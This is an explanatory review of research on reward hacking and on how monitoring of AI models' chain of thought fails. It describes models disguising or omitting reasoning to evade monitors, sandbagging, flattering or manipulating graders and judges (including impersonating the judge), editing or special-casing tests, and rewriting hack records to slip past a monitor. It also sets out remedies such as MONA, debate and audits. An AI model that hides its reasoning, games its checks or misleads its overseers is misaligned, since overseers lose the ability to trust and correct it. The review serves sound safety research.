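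The second task gave the starting side of a coin, then a series of clues about whether it had landed on the same side as before. The model had to name the final side, but the monitor penalised the words for the two sides. In successful runs, the model stopped using those words and kept track of the coin with its own substitutes.

Skaf and colleagues then tested whether the model was using these substitutes. They wrote the opening of its reasoning themselves, always inserting the substitute for the same side of the coin regardless of the puzzle. Across 320 puzzles, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance. When they inserted the same opening without a substitute, accuracy stayed at 98%, so the model had been relying on the substitutes to reach its answers.

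A third task required the model to track what different characters know, and the monitor banned the names that appeared in training. The model replaced those names and also names it had never seen, so it had learned to replace names in general.

These results show that a penalty can change how a model writes a necessary step without changing the step itself. They are weaker evidence about capable monitors, because reasoning that gets past a text search may be obvious to a person or another language model. Skaf and colleagues note that whether reasoning counts as obfuscated always depends on the monitor. They also had difficulty producing the coin result, which they present as a proof of concept.

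Researchers can look for disguised reasoning by replacing a model's chain of thought with a paraphrase and checking whether its answers get worse. If the model relied on a private code, the paraphrase would probably destroy it. When Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview on mathematics problems, performance did not suffer, so the information the model used on those problems must have survived in the ordinary meaning of the text.

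### Habits that carry over to new tasks

A developer might accept some obfuscation on a few training tasks if the model's reasoning stayed open everywhere else. An experiment in 2026 tested this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question came with extra information that the instructions told the model to ignore, but training rewarded the model for using it:

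- Leaked scores from a grader pointed to a wrong answer.
- A user stated a belief before asking a factual question, and agreement earned the reward.
- A faulty function passed a narrow set of leaked tests, and choosing it earned the reward.
- A morally corrupt option benefited the user.

The researchers trained on three of these sets and tested on the fourth, repeating this until each set had been the test. They added 800 ordinary exam questions to the training data. A further test set, never used in training, contained users with false and dangerous medical beliefs. A language model penalised any admission of the hack in either the chain of thought or the short summary that followed it, but never both in the same run. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds.

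With the penalty on the chain of thought, the models hacked the training tasks at close to the maximum rate, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. In the clearest of the four runs, the models also kept hacking on the unseen set and the medical questions, while the monitor's detection rate stayed near zero. The same pattern appeared when the penalty applied only to the summary. Asked about a burn, one model chose the essential oils the user favoured over the correct first aid, and its reasoning gave no sign that it did so because of the user's opinion.

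The training data marked the leaked information with special tags, so the models might have learned only not to mention anything inside the tags. To test this, the researchers rewrote the test questions with the same information in ordinary sentences. For Qwen3-8B, obfuscation still carried over when the unseen set was the faulty code or the leaked scores, though less strongly. It did not carry over to the questions about users' beliefs, and the result for the morally corrupt options was unclear.

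The experiment shows that this kind of transfer can happen, but not how often it does. The clearest runs are unrepresentative, both models belong to the same family, and a model needs no reasoning to pick an answer leaked in the question. A model that had to plan its hack in writing might find it harder to leave the plan out of its chain of thought.

### Penalties on the output alone

Hiding the chain of thought from graders is not enough to protect it if a penalty on the summary can change the reasoning. Drori and colleagues identified two ways this can happen.

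The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output, so an update that makes a model less likely to mention a hack in its final answer may also make it less likely to mention the hack in its reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this parametric spillover.

Conditional spillover occurs because the model's output depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Suppose the output mentions a hack 80% of the time when the reasoning mentions it, and 20% of the time when the reasoning doesn't. If the grader deducts 1 point whenever the output mentions the hack, the average penalty is 0.8 points when the reasoning mentions it and 0.2 points when it doesn't. Training therefore favours reasoning that doesn't mention the hack by 0.6 points, although the grader never sees the reasoning.

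A simplified formula shows where this happens. Let c be the chain of thought, y the output, T the reward for the task and P the penalty on the output. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction

(T − P)·∇log p(c) + (T − P)·∇log p(y | c),

averaged over many attempts. Here ∇log p(c) is the change in parameters that would make this chain of thought more likely, and ∇log p(y | c) is the change that would make the output more likely after it. The penalty belongs to the output but also appears in the part of the update that concerns the reasoning.

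Drori and colleagues' remedy for conditional spillover, reward targeting, removes it from there:

T·∇log p(c) + (T − P)·∇log p(y | c).

The reward for the reasoning now depends only on how well the task went. Parametric spillover can still occur, because both parts of the formula adjust the same parameters. To prevent that, the researchers used one model to write the chain of thought and another to write the output, an arrangement they call mind and face. Separate models do not prevent conditional spillover if the penalty still reaches the model that writes the chain of thought, so complete protection requires both remedies.

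### Three tests and the cost of the remedies

Drori and colleagues trained models in three settings and averaged ten runs for each variant. They penalised something in the output and applied the same check to the chain of thought, but did not use the chain-of-thought result in training.

In the terminal setting, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a checking program. The researchers had randomised the correct answers, so the model could only succeed reliably by reading the answer in the checker's code. In some runs they penalised the word "verifier" in the output, and in others any discussion of reading the code, as judged by a language model. Under either penalty, the model still nearly always submitted the right answer, but its reasoning mentioned reading the code less often. It must still have been reading the code, since it could not have known the answer otherwise.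 The two remedies together eliminated the spillover, and the training reward stayed high.

An earlier version of this experiment, with the smaller Qwen3-4B, offers some evidence on whether hiding reduces the number of puzzles solved. After 10,000 attempts, Qwen3-4B solved 11 percentage points fewer puzzles with the language model's penalty than without it. In a single run four times as long, it solved 87%, above the 82.6% average for the shorter runs. The initial loss may therefore have come more from slow learning than from a lasting effect, though one run isn't enough to establish this. In many attempts, Qwen3-4B read the checker's code and claimed in the same turn that it could not read it.

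Another setting used multiple-choice questions with random correct answers and a hint that gave the answer away, for instance by attributing it to a professor. Qwen3-4B could earn a high reward only by using the hint. When a language model penalised mentions of the hint in the output, such mentions also became much rarer in the chain of thought. In this setting, either remedy alone kept the reasoning transparent about the hint but lowered the training reward, and using both brought the reward close to zero.

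The remaining setting asked Qwen-14B to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing the fully expanded derivative in the output. The expanded form then disappeared from the reasoning as well, and the two remedies restored most of it at the same training reward. A reader objected that this was not an example of hidden behaviour, because the penalised behaviour was writing the expanded form and the model had stopped doing that. Drori and colleagues agreed, and revised the paper to present the polynomial task as a case in which a penalty on outputs greatly changed how a model reasoned, rather than as a case of obfuscation.

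The evidence for obfuscation therefore comes from the terminal and hint settings, where the model had to use the hidden information but did not need to say that it was using it.

A developer could also reward reasoning for being informative. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes an experiment in which a monitor reads the model's reasoning without its final answer and predicts whether a specified outcome will follow. The model gets 4 points if the monitor correctly predicts that outcome, loses 2 if the monitor misses it or raises a false alarm, and gets nothing if the monitor correctly predicts that it will not occur. In one task the outcome is a wrong answer, a stand-in for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). If the monitor spots wrong answers with probability q, a wrong answer earns 6q − 2 on average, while a right answer earns at most 0. The model therefore earns more on average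 from wrong answers than from right ones whenever q is above one third. The paper acknowledges that its reward does not guarantee that general accuracy will be preserved.

### Reasoning that the task requires

A model can leave out a remark more easily than a calculation it depends on. Bürger and colleagues report that Emmons and colleagues made this distinction in 2025. Emmons and colleagues argued that monitoring had failed earlier on tasks the model could solve without writing anything, so its chain of thought could be a justification added after it had computed the answer. They argued that a monitor could rely on the chain of thought when the model needed it to get the answer. In their experiments on tasks that required a chain of thought, they found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability.

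Bürger and colleagues agree that necessity matters but found failures even where the chain of thought was necessary. Their explanation is that a model may need to write down part of a task without needing to write down the part a monitor cares about. For example, a model diagnosing a patient may have to convert laboratory values into familiar units step by step. Once it has done so, it may take account of the patient's age in a single forward pass, which is one run through the network and produces one token. They distinguish four levels:

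- At level 0, the model may not need the chain of thought to reach its answer.
- At level 1, it needs the chain of thought to reach its answer.
- At level 2, it needs the chain of thought to process the particular thing the monitor is looking for.
- At level 3, processing that thing takes a run of consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it.

To test level 1, they gave models difficult classification tasks and added or removed one piece of information at a time. Let p₁ be the chance of a correct answer with the information and p₀ the chance without it, with the model reasoning in writing in both cases. The share of correct answers that must have depended on the information is at least

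R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

provided p₁ is larger than p₀. If the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, R is 20%. A chain of thought that a monitor can rely on should then mention the influence of the patient's sex in at least 20% of correct answers. If it does so in 2%, its score is 2/20, or 0.1, where 1 is the maximum. Bürger and colleagues counted the chain of thought as necessary only if the model gave the correct answer less than 1% of the time without one, and they ignored information that raised the success rate by 8 points or less.

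On a hard medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required a chain of thought, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Failures also occurred at level 2. The study tested four models in all, from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. The method shows how often the reasoning left out a kind of information, but it can't identify which individual answers that information influenced. The tasks were harmless, so they are only an analogy for misbehaviour.

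Bürger and colleagues think Emmons's experiments very likely reached level 3, which would explain why the two sets of results differ. They suggest that the chain of thought becomes monitorable at that level if the run of dedicated passes is long enough. They make exceptions for models that were trained directly against a monitor, have strong control over their reasoning, or produce illegible reasoning.

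This also reconciles most of the penalty experiments. In the hint questions, the model could take the answer from the prompt without discussing it, so a penalty could remove the discussion with little effect on the model's performance. Drori and colleagues therefore see no conflict between their results and the claim about necessary reasoning. In Skaf's coin task, the model needed its notes and kept writing them. The penalty changed only their wording, which was enough to evade a text search, but a better reader might still have understood them.

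The chain of thought is more useful to developers against hacks that require extended planning than against hacks a model can carry out in one step. Much manipulation probably takes only one step. For example, a model can agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, or sound more confident than it should, without planning it first.

Anthropic relies on a cautious version of the same argument. It has little confidence that any frontier model fully reports its reasoning. But if a topic does not appear legibly in Claude Mythos Preview's text, Anthropic expects that the model is not reasoning about it through many successive steps, which limits how sophisticated a hidden plan can be. Anthropic adds that some harmful behaviour, such as subtle sandbagging, may not need many steps.

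### Reasoning exposed to graders by mistake

Anthropic's policy is not to train against monitors that read the chain of thought or the model's internal activity. In April 2026 it disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes were limited to tasks using graphical interfaces, office work and a small group of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the final Mythos Preview model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at reasoning opaquely or keeping secrets.

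Similar incidents had happened before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error that affected less than 0.01% of samples in Opus 4.6's training, mostly near the end. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

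Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, thinks the larger error would have been easy to find by inspecting what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance of seeing none in that sample would be about 1 in 4,000. But if an error affected 0.01% of episodes, the same inspection would find nothing 99 times out of 100. Redwood suggests a test that can run on far more episodes, which changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes.

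In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for seeming to have avoided the problem. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that some of its graders had seen the chain of thought too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this happened in 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the most discussed of the affected models.

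OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much damage. Giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In other experiments, putting more pressure on the chain of thought mostly did not change the properties OpenAI examined.

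Redwood considered this moderately strong evidence and said that OpenAI's investigation had removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about these models. But the evidence can't rule out a small effect on something rare. Suppose the model mentioned a troubling goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader lowered its score only then. That would be 15 attempts in a million overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). These attempts would barely change the grader's average score, but a very large training run might still include enough of them to teach the model not to mention the goal. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that something like this had happened.

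A model that had learned this might still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning when it took one. But the developer would lose an early warning about the model's aims, and perhaps the chance to notice similar aims in later models trained on its text.

Redwood suspects that two other influences matter more than these accidents. One is spillover from training on outputs. The other is that developers train new models partly on text from older ones, which may pass on the habit of leaving things out of the reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that the early training of Claude Mythos Preview used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and that some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

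### What laboratories now do

In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that say automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines also recommend that graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The penalty then doesn't apply directly to the reasoning, but it could still affect the reasoning indirectly if the graders also respond to what the model says about its actions.

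Anthropic says it usually responds to a reward hack found during training by repairing the faulty environment or reward. After early versions of Claude Mythos Preview bypassed restrictions and caused damage in internal use, the company also added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. These tasks gave no reward for completing the work, so the model had nothing to gain from completing it more covertly.

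Anthropic also tested what might happen if a model could adapt to its training monitor. The monitor detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to treat them as severe. One hack it did not catch reliably was a case of manipulation, in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. Anthropic then had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite records of hacks the monitor had caught to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, every hack still counted as severe. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that level. Anthropic considers those conditions unrealistically hard because it does not train against this monitor, but the result gives some idea of the risk of doing so.

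Reasoning may become less informative even when graders never see it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to meaningfully reduce average monitorability. But on some tasks that needed less reasoning, the chain of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

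The documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being caught and sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI saw no sign of the kind of disguised reasoning that Skaf and colleagues produced, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that require little reasoning.

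OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the documentation saying that the standard evaluations, which include conditions without such pressure, also showed a decline. The safety overview gives no cause, so the decline is not evidence that anyone penalised Astra's reasoning.

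Penalising the chain of thought makes other measurements harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment. But if the flags depended partly on the models' written reasoning, a model could also receive fewer of them by writing less about its misbehaviour.

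OpenAI's broader monitoring system includes activation probes that screen a model's internal activity, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier training runs skip this stage and go straight to review by another model. OpenAI concludes from the Astra results that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

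## Evidence the trained model does not control

A stored copy of the original tests stays useful throughout training because the model can't change it. A developer who relies on ratings or written reasoning, which the model can influence, needs another source of information or a training method that gives the model less reason to influence its score.

### Audits that correct the training

Moya and colleagues proved that a verifier's verdicts alone can't separate correct answers from wrong ones that the verifier accepted. Their remedy, projected audit correction, uses audits of accepted answers to adjust each training update.

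Let g be the parameter change that raises the probability of acceptance fastest, which is the direction of ordinary training. Let h be the parameter change that most quickly raises the probability of the errors that audits have found. Subtracting h from g would work against those errors, but because the same parameters produce every answer, it could also slow the growth of acceptance or make correct answers rarer. In one of the researchers' simulations, errors and correct answers both declined at first under this simple correction.

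Projected audit correction subtracts only the part of h that has no effect on total acceptance:

h⊥ = h − (h·g / g·g) g.

Training then moves in the direction g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. At each moment, acceptance grows as fast as it would without the correction. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so any probability that the correction takes from errors goes to correct answers.

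For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.5, 1), and audits have found every error. If λ is 1, the probabilities start to change at these rates:

| Direction of training | Acceptance | Accepted errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| g (no correction) | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| g − h | +0.5 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| g − h⊥ | +1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The formal guarantee assumes that audits cover every accepted error the model has any chance of producing, throughout training. Few developers could meet this condition. Partial coverage can be enough if reducing the audited errors also reduces the others. The correction must also outweigh the reward the verifier gives for errors.

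Moya and colleagues tested partial coverage in their digit-replacement task, where ordinary training had ended with 99.4% of answers accepted and 2.2% correct. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of answers to test prompts were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited each accepted answer with a probability of one quarter. Random audits at that rate can replace full ones if each error found counts four times, to account for errors in the unchecked answers. The estimate is then right on average, but it becomes noisier as audits become rarer. The task probably suited partial auditing, because copying the misleading hint was an easy way to produce an error and the copied hints were similar to each other.

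The audit labels were true by construction, but an explanation that misleads the rater may also mislead a human auditor. In the earlier example, the verifier accepts outputs A, B, C and D. Suppose that A and B are correct, and that an auditor recognises C as an error but mistakes D for a correct output. The correction moves probability away from C without changing total acceptance, so A, B and D together gain what C loses, and some of that gain may go to D.

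Audits can therefore help against both tampering and manipulation. For example, though, an auditor can expose a false medical claim only by using a source other than the model's explanation.

### Ratings after the outcome

A rater can sometimes supply better evidence by waiting to see the consequences before rating. In the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, only the assistant could see the products' features, and simulated customers had to ask about them. Waiting for the real consequences of a purchase would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulated those consequences before the customer gave a rating.

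The simulation took its facts from the product data, not from the assistant's claims. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to mislead, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer.

The researchers then tested the trained assistants on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked an assistant about the products and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether their choice met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

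| Result | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that failed the requirement had a value of −1, buying nothing 0, and a suitable purchase up to 1, depending on its price. A developer who saw only the ratings given before the outcome would have found the two assistants about equally good.

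This is strong evidence that delayed ratings can reduce manipulation when a false claim has a consequence that someone can check. The setting was favourable, though, because each participant had one clear requirement and got a definite answer about it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages. Delay also helps less if the assistant changes what the customer wants, because someone persuaded that they need an expensive feature may still be pleased with it a month later.

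Delayed ratings offer little protection against tampering if the model can change the record of the outcome. For example, a shopping assistant with the ability to edit the product data could also earn a good rating that way.

### Approval of single steps

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) recommend that an overseer judge each action without waiting to see its results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an early action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to prepare an exploit in one step and use it to get reward later. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", training credits each action only with its own immediate reward and the overseer's approval, which depends on whether the action looks useful for the rest of the task.

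In the main coding experiment, a model wrote tests for a problem and then code that had to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose the task is to write a median function. Tests that use only one-number lists are correct but easy to pass. Assume easy and demanding tests both score 1 for correctness, but the model's code scores 1 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the demanding ones.

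| Tests the model writes | Reward credited to writing them, ordinary training | Reward credited to writing them, MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Demanding | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests, while MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them. As expected, over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards but worse code, judged by tests the researchers had kept aside. The setup was partly artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training had something to improve.

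In a second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For instance, it described the finances of an English applicant more doubtfully than the identical finances of a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions. The penalty probably did not cause the model to convey nationality through tone, because the model behaved much the same when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality.

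Another experiment tested tampering in a simple grid world. An agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the block going in. An agent trained to plan far enough ahead obstructed the camera's view and collected the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, as intended.

MONA removes the reward for preparing an exploit, so it helps most against tampering that takes several steps. In principle it also helps against manipulation that takes time, such as gaining a rater's trust now to abuse it later. It doesn't detect either one. However, Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, so MONA doesn't stop a model from flattering a rater or special-casing known tests in a single answer. A model that has already learned to hack elsewhere may also keep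 hacking without further reward.

The protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. When the researchers replaced the overseer's approval with the score a fixed model achieved by finishing the loan task, the hidden signals returned. But keeping results out also means the agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see in advance why it would work. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time and suggested more monitoring instead.

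They consider outcome-based feedback riskier for future systems, and name Liang's method as an example. The central issue in the disagreement is who controls the outcome. Liang's assistant could not alter the product data behind the simulation, so knowledge of the outcome corrected the rating. An agent that works on a computer for hours may be able to change the files, messages and accounts that a rater later inspects.

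### A critic that argues with the model

A rater who lacks the time or skill to find a mistake may still recognise it when someone points it out. In debate training, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on difficult mathematics problems. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

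One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver and the critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was weaker and did not change during training. It voted eight times on each answer. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so six favourable votes gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

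Without a critic, the solver soon learned to manipulate the judge. It used authoritative language, claimed that problems were flawed, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, while the solver's reward rose and its accuracy fell.

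With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. Slower learning may explain part of this stability, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only about half of each batch to the solver's answers. It less obviously explains the higher peak.

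The critic is also a trained model with an incentive to mislead the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but because it got no reward for conceding, it rarely did so by late in training.

The problem was worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solver's answer and falsely accused it of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues ran similar experiments and found that the solver's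 accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

Debate supplies useful information only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge can check it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al.) compared debate with other methods without training the debaters. Debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but otherwise its advantage over simply asking the judge was mixed. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that the critic had to be better than the judge at classifying answers, and that the judge had to verify criticisms rather than trust them. When debate did help, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers.

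Even a critic trained using the correct answers can struggle to convince the judge. In a separate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, such a critic learned to classify solutions accurately when it was rewarded only for doing so, but improved slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the right verdict.

These results support debate as a defence against manipulation, at least in mathematics, where a judge can often check a disputed step. They are weaker evidence for subjective tasks, where the judge may find it harder to tell a plausible objection from a sound one. Debate has no special advantage against tampering unless the critic can see files or logs that reveal it. If an agent edits the tests and the critic reads only the agent's answer, they may debate the code well without the critic or the judge noticing the edit.

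### Monitors used only for measurement

Developers can also keep a monitor's verdicts out of training. They might run the monitor on a sample of episodes to estimate how often a model hacks, without lowering any reward or discarding any answer. The monitor still misses some hacks, but its verdicts don't make those hacks more common. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

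But a measurement is only useful if the developer acts on it. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a model. The first hacks in 10% of episodes, and the monitor catches 90% of its hacks, so it flags 9% of episodes. The second hacks in 20% of episodes, but the monitor catches only 30% of its hacks, so it flags 6%. A developer who chooses the version with fewer flags will choose the one that hacks twice as often.

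Even if the monitor never affects the reward, retraining until a model passes it makes the developer more likely to end up with a model whose hacks the monitor can't see. Suppose 10% of training runs produce an honest model, 89% produce a model that the monitor flags, and 1% produce a model whose hacks it can't see. A single run gives the developer a hidden hacker 1% of the time. If the developer retrains until a model passes, the chance that it is a hidden hacker is one in 11, or about 9%.

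Choosing among finished models with a monitor creates much weaker pressure to evade it than a training penalty does. Choosing among 16 models uses the monitor for one decision, whereas Wong and colleagues scored about 102,000 answers in each of their coding runs. Training can gradually develop a way to evade a monitor through many small improvements, while selection can only pick from the models that training produces.

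Deciding when to stop training is also a way of choosing a model. In Kenton's experiment, the solver's accuracy without a critic rose and then fell, but a developer without the correct answers could not have seen when it peaked. If the developer saves many versions and keeps the one the monitor flagged least, the monitor becomes part of the selection process.

A developer can reduce the problem by using one monitor to choose a model and saving a second check for afterward. The second check should use different evidence, because judges that had no part in training can still miss many of the same hacks. An audit or a set of impossible tasks would be more informative than another language model reading the same answers. But if the model fails and the developer trains replacements until one passes, the second check also becomes part of the selection.

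The risk of favouring models that misbehave secretly comes from the monitor's errors, so it is smaller for tampering that leaves a definite artifact. Re-scoring with a clean copy of the tests reveals a replaced test whatever the model writes, so selecting against test replacement doesn't favour models that do it secretly. No comparable check exists for most manipulation.

If a monitor catches even one agent using a loophole, the developer can also fix the task. Closing the loophole removes the reward for every agent that uses it, including those the monitor missed, but leaves undiscovered loopholes open.

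### A channel for reporting faulty tests

Agents often detect a fault before the developer does. Francesca Gomez tested a way for them to report it in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, published in August 2026. Eight models worked on nine programming problems whose checks rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. Some agents had a tool for reporting defects to an independent authority, some had a written policy against editing tests or hard-coding answers, and some had both. Each model attempted every problem five times under each condition.

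| Condition | Episodes with hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

A brief instruction against reward hacking, without the tool or the policy, reduced the rate only to 16.9%. Agents solved about the same share of problems with both the tool and the policy as with neither, so they were not giving up instead of hacking. With both measures, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models.

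The combination reduced special-casing more than it reduced test edits. Episodes with special-casing fell from 50 to 4, while episodes with edited tests fell from 35 to 15. Some of the edits may have been repairs, because Gomez counted any change to a test file as hacking. Agents edited tests in about 95 episodes across the four conditions, and in 70 of those they also submitted a correct solution. The rates are therefore better evidence of whether agents followed the rules than of how often they earned reward without doing the task.

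Of the 154 reports, 153 named the real defect. A language model that read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments identified the defect in 275 of the 720 episodes where the tool was available. Adding the reports raised this to 348. Agents could also mention a defect in their final answers, but few did. Across all conditions, they raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or comments in 44% of episodes, and in their final answers in 12%.

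It is unclear how much of the effect came from the tool itself, because its instructions also told agents that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests". The nine problems came from one benchmark, and the experiment involved no training. It also covered only faulty tests, so it provides little evidence about manipulation, where the model would have to report that it was misleading the person it was trying to convince.

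Training could change how honest the reports are. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. If graders reward a report before anyone checks it, the agent can gain reward by filing a false one. Suppose a correct solution adds 3 to the reward and the agent solves 20% of the problems. Honest attempts then add 0.6 on average, so an unchecked report that adds 1 would bring more reward even when the tests are sound. Gomez also cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors.

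To avoid rewarding false reports, a developer can reward a report only if an audit confirms the defect. The agent writes the report, but the auditor can check it without trusting the agent, by comparing the test it names with the specification.
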